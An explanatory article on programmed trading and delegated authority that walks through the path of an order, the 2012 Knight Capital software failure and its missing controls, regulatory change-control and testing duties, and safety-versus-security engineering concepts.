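# Delegating authority to automated systems: programmed trading and its safety and security requirements

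## What programmed trading is and what is delegated to it

Programmed trading is trading in which a computer program decides on or places orders. An order is an instruction to buy or sell a stated quantity of an asset, such as a company's shares, a cryptocurrency, or a futures contract (a binding agreement to trade at a set price on a later date). Once another party accepts the order, the trade binds whoever the order was placed for. So a program that can place orders can spend its owner's money or sell its owner's property without anyone checking the transaction first.

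Delegated authority is the power to act for someone else with binding effect, within stated limits and without approval of each act. The principal is the person or organisation that the system acts for and that bears the result. The mandate sets out what the system may do, for what purpose and within which limits. It can be a line in a settings file or a long investment policy, and is sometimes split between the two.

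According to *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), published by the futures industry's trade association, FIA, traders on futures exchanges first shouted their orders across a floor, began to click on screens in the 1990s, and in the 2000s built systems that traded automatically. Share markets began to automate earlier, and by 1976 computers were carrying orders to the floor of the New York Stock Exchange.

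### Neighbouring terms

Programmed trading is most easily confused with *program trading*, which in the narrower sense means trading a basket of shares together, such as every stock in an index. The New York Stock Exchange long defined it as trading fifteen or more different stocks worth at least $1 million in total. A person could decide on such a trade; the computer mattered because it delivered all the orders at once. The phrase became notorious with the crash of October 1987, and people have used it loosely ever since.

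Algorithmic execution begins after someone has decided to buy or sell. The program looks for a good way to carry out the decision, usually by splitting a large order into small ones. High-frequency trading is defined by its speed, whatever strategy the program follows. The program sends, changes and cancels orders within thousandths of a second or less, holds each position briefly and tends to end the day owning little or nothing.

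A trading agent is a system built on a language model (a model trained to produce text) that receives a goal and chooses and places trades to reach it. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, contrasts such agents with older quantitative systems, which concentrate on predicting prices or returns. An agent repeatedly takes in market information, draws on a record of earlier experience, reasons, trades and adjusts to the outcome. The survey limits its core group to 80 studies in which the system produces something tradable, such as an order or a change of position, and its developers tested those actions against a real or simulated market.

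These categories overlap. A trading agent may hand its order to an execution algorithm, and a basket trade may go out at high frequency. One therefore has to follow an order from beginning to end to determine how much a principal has delegated.

### The path of one order

Suppose a pension fund owns 100,000 shares in a company, priced at about $50 each and worth about $5 million in total. The fund has a *long position*: it owns the shares and gains if the price rises. (Someone with a *short position* has sold borrowed shares and must buy them back later, so they gain if the price falls and face a potentially unlimited loss if it rises.) The fund is the client of an asset management firm, which manages the fund's money under a contract and uses a program to trade. The fund therefore delegates authority to the firm, and the firm delegates authority to the program. The firm cannot properly give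 the program wider authority than it received from the fund.

The program starts from data such as prices, trading volumes, the fund's holdings and perhaps news. Nobody has committed any money yet, but whoever controls the data has some control over what follows. A legal commentary on Mondaq gives an example. An executive tells an agent to keep her employer's shares below 25% of her portfolio, which is worth £1 million and includes £250,000 of those shares. She then moves £200,000 of cash to an account that the agent does not monitor, which changes the agent's data but not its instruction. The shares now make up about 31% of the portfolio the agent can measure, so it has to sell a little over £50,000 worth to get back below 25%, assuming the proceeds stay in the portfolio.

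The next step is deciding what to trade. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of the public evidence on automated investing, describes how information is converted into a trade. The information yields a forecast or a ranking, a rule turns that into a target holding, and the trade is the difference between the target and the portfolio's current holding.

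trade = target holding − current holding

For the pension fund, the target is zero and the current holding is 100,000 shares, so the trade is a sale of 100,000. Zhu and Cai define the current holding as the one that earlier trades actually produced, which may differ from the one the program aimed at. If the program's record of the current holding is wrong, it will place the wrong order even if the target is sensible.

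The order states the side (buy or sell), the quantity and usually a *limit price*, the worst price the sender will accept. A sell order with a limit of $49.80 can trade at $49.80 or higher and otherwise waits. A waiting order is called a working order, and it counts towards *exposure*, the money at risk from positions held plus orders sent but not yet filled. FIA recommends that position limits include working orders, even those that cannot trade immediately. If the program sends its order to sell the fund's 100,000 shares, receives no confirmation and sends it again, a limit that counted only the position would allow both orders, because the fund still owns 100,000 shares. If both trade, the fund has sold 200,000 shares and is short 100,000, an unintended risk of $5 million.

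A router then picks the venue, meaning the exchange or other marketplace where the order is sent. A large American company's shares trade on many venues at once, and the choice affects the price, the speed and the chance that the order is filled. The router is a program, often the broker's, so the client may have delegated the choice of venue without giving it much thought.

The next party is the broker, which provides access to the exchange and is responsible for the orders that pass through it. It applies pre-trade checks, which are automatic tests that an order must pass before it reaches the market. According to FIA, the trader, the broker and the exchange can each cap order size, for different reasons. The trader's cap reflects the trader's own risk tolerance, the broker's is based on a review of the customer, and the exchange sets one for each product to keep an outsized order from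 distorting the price. Some customers send orders through the broker's systems, while others connect directly to the exchange, and the broker sets their limits with a tool that the exchange supplies. In either case, the broker can refuse an order or withdraw the customer's access, but it has no say in whether the pension fund should sell.

At the venue, a matching system pairs buyers with sellers, commonly giving priority to the best price and then to the earliest order. The venue has authority to reject an order or halt trading under its rules. A *fill* is the execution of all or part of an order, and an order for 100,000 shares may well be executed as dozens of fills at slightly different prices. Each fill binds the fund. Before a fill, the firm can still try to cancel the order, but the Mondaq commentary points out that preventing an agent from creating a new order is different from cancelling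 one already with the broker.

Settlement, the exchange of shares for cash, normally happens one business day after the trade in the United States. By then nobody on the selling side has a decision left to make. Exchanges have policies for erroneous trades, but a firm cannot count on them to cancel a sale it merely regrets.

An order's path can be shorter on a decentralised crypto exchange, where a program can send a signed transaction straight to a smart contract (code that runs on a blockchain and moves the assets itself), with no broker to refuse it. Zhu and Cai analyse these markets separately from listed shares, partly because others can reorder the transactions before they take effect.

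### Access, authority and skill

People often confuse a system's access to a market, its authority to trade and its skill at trading. A system has access if it has a working connection and the credentials to use it. It has authority if the principal has granted it the power to trade. Its skill is judged by its results. A test program connected to the live market by mistake has access but no authority. If a customer authorises an agent that trades badly, its losing trades bind the customer as much as profitable ones would.

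Zhu and Cai treat a platform's connection for orders as evidence of connectivity, but not of safe operation or investment skill. They also require documented delegated authority before they call a system autonomous, and do not consider the ability to use tools sufficient.

Zhu and Cai find real progress in prediction and text processing, but no general AI method for which the public record shows lasting profit after costs across different market conditions. Those costs are fees, the gap between buying and selling prices, the effect of the investor's own orders on the price, delay, financing and venue-specific charges. If a program correctly predicts a rise of 0.30% but the round trip costs 0.35%, the trade loses money. Zhu and Cai cite a forward-looking test of AI-managed household portfolios in which the holdings could be concentrated and the abnormal returns were not statistically significant.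 Their review covers only public evidence, and proprietary systems may do better. Only 47 of the 80 trading systems in the core group of Xia and colleagues came with explicit transaction costs, so much of the published performance is hard to interpret.

Past profits do not establish that a program will stay within its mandate, so giving it authority to trade needs a separate justification. A program can also lose money on every trade without exceeding its mandate.

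### One task, four degrees of delegation

The pension fund's sale can involve very little delegation or a great deal. The table shows who makes each choice.

| What the program does | Whether to sell | How many shares | When and at what price | Who sends the orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| Executes a schedule | Person | Person | Person, in advance | Program |
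| Chooses timing and price | Person | Person, as a target | Program, within limits | Program |
| Decides whether to sell at all | Program | Program | Program | Program |

As an adviser, the program might estimate that selling over two days will cost less than selling in one. A trader reads the estimate and enters the order. This delegates no authority to the program, although a trader who accepts every suggestion without reading it has given up more authority than the table shows.

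A schedule leaves the program no discretion. The simplest kind sells equal amounts at equal intervals. For example, a program selling 100,000 shares over an American trading day of six and a half hours could send an order for about 1,282 shares every five minutes, or 78 orders in all. Each order is still binding, and no one approves it individually. An error in the quantity, or a "buy" where there should be a "sell", will repeat until something stops it.

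With discretion over timing and price, the program can sell faster when there are many buyers and hold back when there are few. The firm might limit it to 10% of the shares traded in the market and forbid sales below $48. If only 600,000 shares trade that day, the program can sell at most 60,000, and if the price drops below $48 at noon, it sells nothing further. So although a person chose the figure of 100,000, the program's timing and the limits determine how many shares the fund actually sells.

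In the broadest delegation, the mandate names a purpose, such as keeping the fund's exposure to the company prudent, and the program works out whether that calls for a sale. The Mondaq commentary draws the important legal line here, between carrying out a settled instruction and exercising continuing investment judgement. In its example, an employee's share award vests, meaning that the shares become hers. A standing instruction to sell enough of them to pay the tax is mainly execution. An agent that looks at her cash, her tax position and the share price on the day to decide how many shares to sell is exercising investment judgement, even if it arrives at the same number.

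Rules on trading by company insiders already address this kind of delegation. Britain's former Model Code allowed trading plans based on fixed terms, an independent person's discretion, or a written formula, algorithm or computer program. The American rule, Rule 10b5-1, accepts fixed formulas and also discretion delegated to another person who has no inside information, provided the insider keeps no later influence over whether, when or how the trades occur. According to the commentary, people still have influence when an agent exercises judgement, but they exert it earlier, through the mandate, the data and the constraints.

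### Why firms delegate

The obvious reason to delegate trading to a program is speed. A person needs about a quarter of a second to react, and prices can change many times in that period. Once competitors have automated, a firm that trades by hand will keep finding that the price it saw is no longer available, so delegation is not entirely voluntary.

Volume matters at least as much. A firm that sold 500 different holdings on the five-minute schedule described above would send 39,000 orders in a day. Trading hours are also getting longer, and covering them takes either people awake at all hours or a program running. Crypto markets never close, and Robinhood, an American brokerage for individual investors, plans to offer round-the-clock trading in shares, seven days a week, before the end of 2026.

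Programs are also consistent, since a fixed rule gives the same answer to the same inputs throughout the day. This is useful when the rule is right, but a program with a wrong rule makes the same mistake every time.

Wages are only part of what programmed trading can save. If the pension fund sold everything at once and lowered its average price by 1%, it would lose $50,000. Selling gradually in small pieces might avoid most of that loss. Zhu and Cai add that AI can cut research time and make it easier to audit how a decision was made, benefits that may justify a system even if its trades earn nothing extra. They rightly don't count saved hours as investment performance.

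### Agent-operated retail accounts in 2026

Until recently, those who delegated trading to programs were mostly institutions. In May 2026 Robinhood launched Agentic Trading, and on its second-quarter results call it described the first version as a way for customers to build AI agents that trade shares, options and crypto. By 29 July, according to Robinhood's *Form 8-K* (2026), a filing with the American securities regulator, nearly 100,000 customers had opened such accounts, which held over $100 million. The company had 28.4 million funded customers at the end of June, so roughly one in 280 had opened an agentic account, with a little over $1,000 in each on average.

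Agentic accounts have grown quickly since then. The undated Mondaq commentary attributes to Robinhood a later count of more than 150,000 customers, about half of one per cent of the 28.7 million funded customers that Robinhood (2026) reported for the end of September. Assets in the accounts more than doubled. On the third-quarter call of 27 October, chief executive Vlad Tenev put them at over $250 million, according to the Chinese transcript in 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). That is about 0.06% of the $396 billion on the whole platform at the end of September. Tenev stressed that the accounts start empty, so customers must choose to move money in.

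Using an agent has also become easier. Robinhood customers at first had to connect an outside tool such as Claude Code or Codex, two AI programs for writing software. In September the company launched "Robinhood Agents" inside its mobile app, according to Asianet Newsable's *HOOD Stock Drops 5% After-Hours*.

These numbers come from one brokerage with a product to promote, and they count accounts opened, some of which may never have traded. They also don't measure how much the customers have delegated. One customer may have an agent carry out trades she has already chosen, while another may tell it to make money and check on it once a week. The Mondaq commentary describes Robinhood's forthcoming Loops feature as standing strategies that run in the background and trade when specified conditions are met. Depending on who writes the conditions, this could be fairly close to a conventional conditional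 order.

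## The Knight Capital failure and the control of software changes

Even a program with almost no discretion can commit its owner to billions of dollars of unwanted trades if it is not running the software its owner meant to run. This happened on 1 August 2012 at Knight Capital, a Jersey City broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares, for itself and its customers. In roughly 45 minutes Knight traded more than 397 million shares by mistake, and it lost over $460 million on the resulting positions.

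The details come from the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets. Knight agreed to the order as a settlement, without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them.

### How a disused function came back

Knight sent orders to exchanges through a router called SMARS. The router received a *parent* order from elsewhere in Knight's systems, for example to buy 1,000 shares, and sent out smaller *child* orders until it had bought them all. The parent order set the quantity, and the router had no authority to trade more than that.

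An old function in the router, Power Peg, relied on a counter of filled shares. With a parent order for 1,000 shares and child orders of 100, the counter would stop the function after the tenth fill. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its live servers, where an order could still trigger it. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code for use in another application. The counter could then no longer stop Power Peg when an order was filled, and nobody retested the function. The defect did no harm for seven years because nothing called the function.

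In 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was preparing to launch its Retail Liquidity Program, a scheme for small investors' orders, on 1 August. Knight wrote new router code for the program and intended to delete Power Peg at the same time. The new code reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no setting that selects which code handles an order. A "yes" selected the new function on servers with the new code but still selected Power Peg on servers with the old code.

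Knight began installing the new code in stages on 27 July. A technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

When the market opened on 1 August, the seven updated servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending child orders regardless of how many shares Knight had already bought or sold. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were full, but that information never reached the router. The pension fund's program in the earlier example sold twice the intended quantity because one confirmation went missing, whereas Knight's server did not use confirmations at all and had no limit at which to stop.

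Customers had authorised only the quantities on their orders, but the router had access to the exchanges and could send more. The exchanges accepted the extra orders as Knight's own, and Knight had to honour the trades.

### Forty-five minutes of trading

Knight had a chance to find the mistake before the market opened. From about 8:01 that morning, some early orders for the new programme caused an internal system to email a group of staff. The emails mentioned SMARS and an error, "Power Peg disabled", which referred to a function the firm had not used for nine years. The system had sent 97 of these emails by 9:30, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

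After the opening, senior staff saw large positions building up in the 33 Account, an internal account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to the unfilled part of any parent order. The account collected positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. The technology team searched for the fault while the router stayed connected and kept trading. In one attempted fix, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This left Power Peg on those servers too, and more incoming orders triggered it.

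Only 212 customer orders went through the defective code. They led to more than 4 million executions in 154 stocks, or about 19,000 executions for each customer order. Knight ended up with a long position of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and a short position of about $3.15 billion in the other 74. Its average pace was therefore

($3.5 billion + $3.15 billion) ÷ 45 minutes ≈ $148 million of new positions a minute

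or nearly $2.5 million a second. The true pace probably varied, since the attempted fix spread the fault to more servers. A person who took two minutes to read an email and telephone a colleague would, at the average rate, have come back to almost $300 million of additional positions.

The trading also moved prices. In 75 of the stocks, Knight's executions made up more than 20% of the volume and contributed to price moves of over 5%. In 37 of those, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for over half of all trading. The loss came to about 7% of the combined positions, probably in part because a buyer on that scale pushes the price up when it buys and down when it sells.

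Knight paid a $12 million penalty, about 2.6% of what it had already lost, and agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. In its press release, the SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of their connections to markets.

### What the missing controls would have done

The SEC found failures in several parts of the firm. Some of the missing controls could have prevented the accident, some could only have shortened it, and others would only have left a better record. The table sorts them by the direct effect they would have had on 1 August and lists the condition each effect depends on.

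| What Knight lacked | Likely effect | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| A second person's check of the installation | Prevent | The check covers all eight servers |
| A retest of Power Peg after the 2005 change | Prevent | Knight repairs or deletes the faulty code |
| A procedure for monitoring the warning emails | Prevent | Someone understands them before 9:30 |
| A comparison of orders leaving the router with orders entering it | Shorten to moments | A mismatch blocks further orders automatically |
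| A firm-wide capital limit tied to order entry | Shorten | The limit is low and counts longs and shorts separately |
| Automatic alerts on the position monitor | Shorten | Staff act on the alert |
| Guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system | Shorten | Staff can disconnect it at once |
| A complete written description of controls | Record only | None |
| A correctly worded certificate from the chief executive | Record only | None |

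The router comparison addresses the fault most directly. If Knight had added up the child orders for each parent and blocked any excess, Power Peg could have run without exceeding the customers' quantities. The European Union's securities regulator (ESMA, 2026) tells firms in a non-binding briefing to check the cumulative total of child orders this way, to catch possible loops in the program that sends them.

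A capital limit would have let some bad orders through, and its usefulness depends on how high it is set. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the 33 Account but had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. At its average pace, the router would have exceeded that limit in less than a second. It would have reached a working firm-wide limit of $100 million in about 41 seconds. If the loss had shrunk in proportion, it would have been around $7 million. A limit on the net position, with shorts subtracted from longs, would have performed far worse, because Knight's net position at the end was only $350 million. Knight already knew how to build an automatic stop, since one of its trading groups had one for certain strategies, triggered by limits on profit and loss.

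Knight did have a price control, which capped the price of a parent order and its child orders at 9.5% beyond the best price in the market when the order reached the router. Many stocks moved less than that, so the cap did not stop orders in them. It also did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened and were meant for the exchange's opening auction, which included the 212 orders.

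Clear instructions would probably have helped more than better alerts. Knight's position monitor had no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so the person watching had to remember them, and its figures fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff still noticed the positions at the opening, but they had no rule for when to disconnect the router before they knew the cause. Assuming positions grew at the average pace, disconnecting it after five minutes would have left Knight with positions of about $740 million instead of $6.65 billion.

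The chief executive had certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the Market Access Rule, when he should have certified that its controls did comply. Correct wording would not have stopped an order that morning. The reviews behind the certificate mattered more, because staff mostly listed the controls Knight already had and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Daniel Hawke, then head of the SEC's market abuse unit, said that brokers must look at each component and "ask themselves what would happen if the component malfunctions".

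Knight had an earlier accident in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend disaster-recovery exercise and produced live quotes from it on the Monday. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It added a check of the test data to a checklist and restricted that one system, but did not look broadly at whether its other systems could send erroneous orders, though the accident had given it reason to.

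Hindsight makes all these controls look more obvious than they were. Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013) quotes the safety researcher Sidney Dekker's argument that listing what people should have done does not explain why they acted as they did, and notes that Knight's engineers were trying to get the firm ready for a new exchange programme. This is a fair objection to using the table to explain anyone's conduct, but the table can still help a firm choosing its own controls to see which of them can stop an order.

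### Deciding what counts as a change

Change control is the procedure an organisation uses to propose, test, approve, install and, if necessary, reverse changes to a working system. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) makes much of it compulsory for investment firms that trade by algorithm. Its main testing duties apply to algorithms that lead to the execution of orders. Programs are exempt if they only make investment decisions, which people then execute by non-automated means.

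A firm first has to recognise when a change is worth testing. ESMA defines a material change as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, its risks or its compliance with the rules. A new data supplier, a new market, a different limit or a retrained model can count. ESMA also warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

Settings need the same attention as code. According to FIA's *Guide to the Development and Operation of Automated Trading Systems* (2015), a firm can often change risk limits and algorithm parameters without releasing new software. FIA advises firms to consider switching a system off before changing its settings, since it can be hard to predict how the changes will affect a running program. Knight's reused flag raises a similar problem, because a value of "yes" meant different things on different servers.

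### Testing before release

The European Commission's regulation requires a firm to use an environment separate from the live one to test whether an algorithm behaves as intended. The live environment includes market data, databases and risk controls as well as the trading program. The separation must stop test orders from reaching the exchange. It must also stop test data from reaching a live program, which happened at Knight in October 2011.

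A unit test checks one small piece of code, an integration test checks whether the pieces work together, and a regression test checks that a change has not broken something that used to work. Knight needed a regression test in 2005, when it altered the counter for a different application and disabled Power Peg as a result. FIA advises firms to consider testing systems connected to a change even when those systems stay the same.

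A conformance test checks only whether a program communicates properly with an exchange, meaning that its orders interact with the matching system as intended and it processes the exchange's data adequately. Firms must run one before deploying or materially updating an algorithm, and again when the exchange materially changes its own system. The test wouldn't necessarily have caught Knight's error, because the system sent far too many child orders, but exchanges accepted and executed them.

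The regulation requires a firm to stress-test its systems at least once a year with twice the highest message volume and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. The tests must also cover the controls around the algorithm, which matters because a monitor like Knight's can fall behind when staff need it most. ESMA acknowledges that doubling the trading volume through the whole process, from creating an order to handling the completed trade, is harder than doubling the messages, and asks for reasonable assurance that the systems could cope.

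### Approving and checking the installation

The European Commission requires someone designated by senior management to authorise each new algorithm or substantial update. A designated person must also review every material change to the live trading environment before it is made, with larger changes reviewed in more depth. The firm must record what it changed and when, who made the change and who approved it. It must also tell the traders in charge, the compliance staff and the risk managers about changes in how its systems function.

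These duties mostly concern decisions made before installation. At Knight, a reviewer could have found the new code correct and approved it without preventing the accident, because the error came when the technician copied the code to the servers. The second person therefore has to check what is running on the servers. FIA recommends giving every software release a unique version number and having both support staff and trading staff verify it after installation. A list of the version numbers on Knight's eight servers would have shown that one didn't match the other seven. A computer can also make this comparison and keep the router from starting until all the numbers agree.

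Firms have adopted many of these practices, though unevenly. The *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority covered ten firms that trade with their own money. Most had formal deployment procedures and a clear definition of a material change. Some required a senior manager to approve every change, however small, and some looked for changes that staff had wrongly classed as immaterial. Others had out-of-date policies or unclear procedures. The review drew on the firms' own assessments, supporting documents, data and meetings, so it is better evidence of how firms organise their controls than of how many accidents the controls prevent.

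### Releasing a change in stages

Before deploying an algorithm, a firm must set limits on the number of different assets the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions and the number of venues it uses. The European Commission calls for cautious limits and closer monitoring at this stage, even if the algorithm has already worked well in another market. The FCA found firms sending small pilot trades to the live market and examining the results closely before going further.

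Knight had also released its code in stages, server by server. But the exchange's programme did not start until 1 August, so the updated servers had no live orders of the new kind to process before then. All 212 orders then arrived without a tight limit on what the router could do with them. A safer release would have started with a few small orders and a low cap on the total quantity the router could send.

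Those few orders would still have had to reach the right server. Suppose the router had assigned each pilot order at random to one of its eight servers. A single order would have missed the faulty one seven times out of eight. For *n* orders, the chance of reaching the faulty server at least once is

1 − (7/8)ⁿ

which is about 74% for ten orders and 98% for thirty. Deliberately sending one order to each server would find the fault with eight orders, provided that someone checked the quantities.

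### Removing old code and rehearsing a rollback

Firms may leave old code in place because deleting it can itself cause faults. If the code stays on a live server, they have to make sure that nothing can call it and retest it whenever related code changes. The SEC criticised Knight for having no written protocol for this. The European regulation's articles on testing and deployment do not mention unused code specifically, but they require methods to ensure that a trading system "does not behave in an unintended manner". The safest course is to delete disused code in a separate, tested release and give each new function a new flag. A server that missed the update would then not recognise the flag, and the firm could program it to reject such orders.

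A rollback returns a system to an earlier version after a bad release. FIA describes it as restoring the live environment to its "prior stable state", and offers the alternative of disabling only the part that cannot be verified. Knight's team removed the new code, but orders carrying the reused flag kept coming in, and the old version had been stable only when it received no such orders.

A rehearsal should therefore use the orders that will arrive on the day of the release. In a test environment, the team would install the new version, start a flow of flagged orders, restore the old version and count the orders sent out. At Knight, this would have exposed Power Peg before the launch. During a real emergency, the firm should stop sending orders, using a kill switch if it has one, before it changes any software. A rollback can't undo trades already made, so the firm also needs a plan for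 the positions it is left with.

FIA recommends deciding in advance when staff may bypass the normal steps for an emergency change. Otherwise, the people under the most pressure have to decide how much testing to skip.

### What backtests and simulations cannot show

A backtest runs a trading program on past market data to see what it would have done. A simulation can also include invented events or a model of how other traders respond. Both can find errors without risking money in the market, but they don't fully reproduce what happens when the program has the authority to place real orders.

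In a simple backtest, past prices do not react to the program's orders. If the historical record shows 1,000 shares for sale at $50, the backtest might let the program buy 20,000 at that price, while in a real market it would have to pay more or wait. The difference may be slight for a small trader, but Knight accounted for more than half of all trading in 37 stocks, so historical prices would have been almost useless for estimating the cost of its mistake.

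A simulation also tests only the software loaded into it. Knight's new code worked on the seven servers that received it, and it could have passed any number of simulated trading days without revealing that the eighth server still held the old version. Wrong connections, missing files and forgotten settings often exist only on the live system, so firms need to check the installation even after thorough testing.

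A clean test result also cannot rule out rare failures. Suppose a program completes 1,000 simulated trading days without a serious fault. If the chance of a serious fault is *p* per day, and the days are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. With *p* at 0.3%, this is about 5%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the test therefore cannot rule out a rate as high as about one serious fault every 333 trading days, or roughly every 16 months. Even this limit holds only if the simulated days resemble real ones.

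The choice of scenarios also limits what testing can show. The FCA found that some firms replayed past periods of market stress, some invented theoretical ones and some did both, while the weaker firms did not seem to consider a wide range of conditions. Firms that bought algorithms from suppliers relied on the suppliers' simulations, although under the European Commission's regulation a firm remains fully responsible for testing the algorithms it uses. FIA accepts that testing may miss faults and advises firms to supplement it with risk controls and support staff.

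## How delegated authority changes the analysis of safety and security

Knight Capital's loss was a failure of *safety*, which is protection against harm from faults and accidents. If an intruder had taken over the same router and sent the same orders, it would have been a failure of *security*, which is protection against harm from misuse and attack. Engineers have developed separate disciplines for safety and security, and a program with authority to trade needs both.

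### Working from the harm or from the adversary

A safety engineer starts with the harm and works backwards. In *Critical System Properties*, a survey of methods for systems whose failure could be serious, Rushby (1994) gives the example of air traffic control, where the harm to avoid is a mid-air collision. Whether two planes collide depends partly on how alert the pilots are, which the control system cannot govern. Its designers therefore concentrate on a *hazard*, a state of the system that can lead to harm. Here the hazard is two planes coming too close, for example within two miles horizontally. The designers look for everything that could cause that state and remove those causes where they can. Warning devices and special training are weaker remedies.

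For a trading program, the harm might be a ruinous loss. Its designers cannot control whether the price falls after an unwanted purchase, but they can prevent the program from sending orders without a working limit on their total. Operating without that limit is a hazard even when the firm profits from it.

Safety engineers also distinguish safety from reliability. A reliable program does what its specification requires, even if the specification is wrong and following it does harm. They use *safety* to describe a whole system in its environment. *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2022) draws this conclusion from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson's definitions, because safety depends on whether accidents occur, and accidents occur in an environment. The same trading code may be harmless in an account holding $1,000 and dangerous in one holding $1 billion. Jeffrey Snover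 makes a similar argument in a post that the Berkman Klein Center (2026) summarises, objecting that talk of "AI safety" treats AI as a system when it is a component of one.

Security engineers start from the assets worth protecting, the adversaries who might attack them, and the permissions that people and programs hold. In *Safety and Security*, Anderson finds that safety and security engineers follow similar processes but use different terms. Safety engineers go from a hazard analysis to a safety case, which argues that a system is acceptably safe, while security engineers go from a threat model, which describes possible attackers and their methods, to a security policy.

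An adversary makes risk much harder to estimate. Safety engineers usually combine the severity of a harm with its probability. Ladkin, in *The Notion of Security Risk*, argues that probability is the wrong concept for attacks, which depend on people's motives and knowledge and so can change while the system stays the same. In his example, an electrical protection device malfunctions about once a year, but an intruder who can reprogram it can make it malfunction every day, even if the owner keeps replacing it. Likewise, a false price that reaches a trading program by accident once a year could arrive every morning if someone learns how to send it. Ladkin would instead rate a weakness by the barriers that remain: whether anyone knows of it, whether a method of exploiting it exists and whether an attacker can get that method into the system.

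Safety engineering has traditionally assumed that users make honest mistakes but do not try to disrupt the system, according to *Sustaining Security and Safety in ICT* (2022). Menon and Vidalis add that accidents are usually visible at once, whereas a security breach can continue undetected.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby distinguish safety, which concerns the harm a system does to its environment, from security, which concerns the harm the environment does to the system. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) adopts this distinction in proposing separate Chinese terms for the two. A single order from a trading program can involve both kinds of harm, as when a false price from outside leads the program to make a binding sale.

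### Burns, McDermid and Dobson on degrees of harm

In 1992 Burns, McDermid and Dobson proposed a distinction between safety and security that does not depend on intent. Gleirscher and Kugele (2019) quote their definitions in *Assurance of System Safety*. A service is safety-critical in a given context if its behaviour "could be sufficient to cause absolute harm" to resources that the enterprise operating it is responsible for. It is security-critical if its behaviour could be sufficient to cause relative harm to those resources, but never absolute harm.

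The causal part of these definitions concerns what the service's behaviour could cause, so a service can be critical even if it never breaks down. Gleirscher and Kugele give the example of a mobile robot that cannot stop early enough for moving obstacles. It could kill someone while every component works as designed. Similarly, a trading program with no fault in its code can sell at a disastrous price.

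The other part concerns the degree of harm, and applying it to money takes some judgement. Suppose a firm calls a loss absolute if the firm could not recover from it. A program that can lose at most 1% of the firm's capital is then security-critical, but the same program becomes safety-critical if the limit is raised to 100%. On this reading, the classification depends on how much authority the firm has granted the program.

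These definitions also prevent a service from belonging to both classes. *Envisioning a Safety Island to Enable HPC Devices in Safety-Critical Domains* (2023), a paper on protective hardware for powerful computers, holds that every safety-critical system is also security-critical, because an attacker could deliberately cause a failure that might otherwise happen by accident. Burns, McDermid and Dobson classify a service by the worst harm it could do, while the hardware paper considers who or what might cause the harm. The second approach is more useful for programmed trading, since even a modest loss can result from either a fault or an attack.

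Gleirscher and Kugele offer a common principle for safety and security, "the protection of an asset from an undesired event caused by an agent". For a trading program, the asset is the principal's money and the undesired event is a trade the principal would not have wanted. The agent could be the program itself or someone manipulating it.

### Why a permitted order can do the harm

Delegated authority creates a problem that a check of permissions cannot solve:

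1. A principal authorises a program to place orders of a certain kind without approval of each one.
2. A very harmful order can be of that kind.
3. A check of identity and permission establishes who sent an order and whether that sender may place orders of that kind.
4. The harmful order therefore passes the check.
5. To prevent the harm, the principal must also limit what permitted orders can add up to.

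The second step is the one to resist. Perhaps the principal could define the permission so narrowly that no harmful order fits it. Take the pension fund that owns 100,000 shares at $50 and sells about 1,282 of them every five minutes. The firm might cap each order at 2,000 shares, which every scheduled order satisfies. If a fault makes the program send one of these orders every second for ten minutes, it will have tried to sell

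600 × 1,282 = 769,200 shares

worth about $38 million, and every order was below the cap.

The firm could instead write the total into the permission:

shares sold + shares in open sell orders ≤ 100,000

This works, but using it means accepting the argument, because the check must now keep count of earlier orders. Rushby describes a similar technique in databases. A bank doesn't need to trust each transaction to keep an account in order, because the software that manages all the transactions can refuse any that would overdraw the account. It decides based on the state of the account, regardless of who sent the transaction.

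A trader who approves every order provides some of this protection without a written rule. She would probably notice the tenth identical sale, and certainly the six-hundredth. Once the firm delegates trading to an automated system, she no longer approves each order, so the firm has to explicitly state a limit that she might have applied from common sense.

According to Rushby, ordinary software verification typically shows that each layer of a program does enough to support the layer above, but not that the layer does nothing else. It could therefore miss a failure like that of Knight's router, which bought the shares its customers had ordered and kept buying after those orders were filled.

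Rushby argues that a security kernel, a small protected component that controls what the rest of a computer system can do, can stop the system from doing certain things it should not do but cannot make it do what it should. Limits on orders have the same weakness. If the pension fund needs to sell before a price collapse and its program does nothing, the limit will not make it sell.

### One oversized sale and its possible causes

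Now suppose the pension fund needs $500,000 in cash and its program should sell 10,000 of the 100,000 shares, but it sells all of them for about $5 million. The program has permission to sell the fund's shares, and the fund owns them all, so neither permission checks nor a ban on short selling would stop the sale.

The cause might be a coding fault. As in Knight's router, the count of filled shares fails to stop the program, so it keeps running until no shares are left.

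The code might also correctly implement a wrong requirement. For example, a specification might require the program to sell 10,000 shares whenever the fund's cash is below $500,000, and the program checks the balance once a minute. Because the money from a sale arrives only at settlement, on the next business day, the program makes ten sales in ten minutes.

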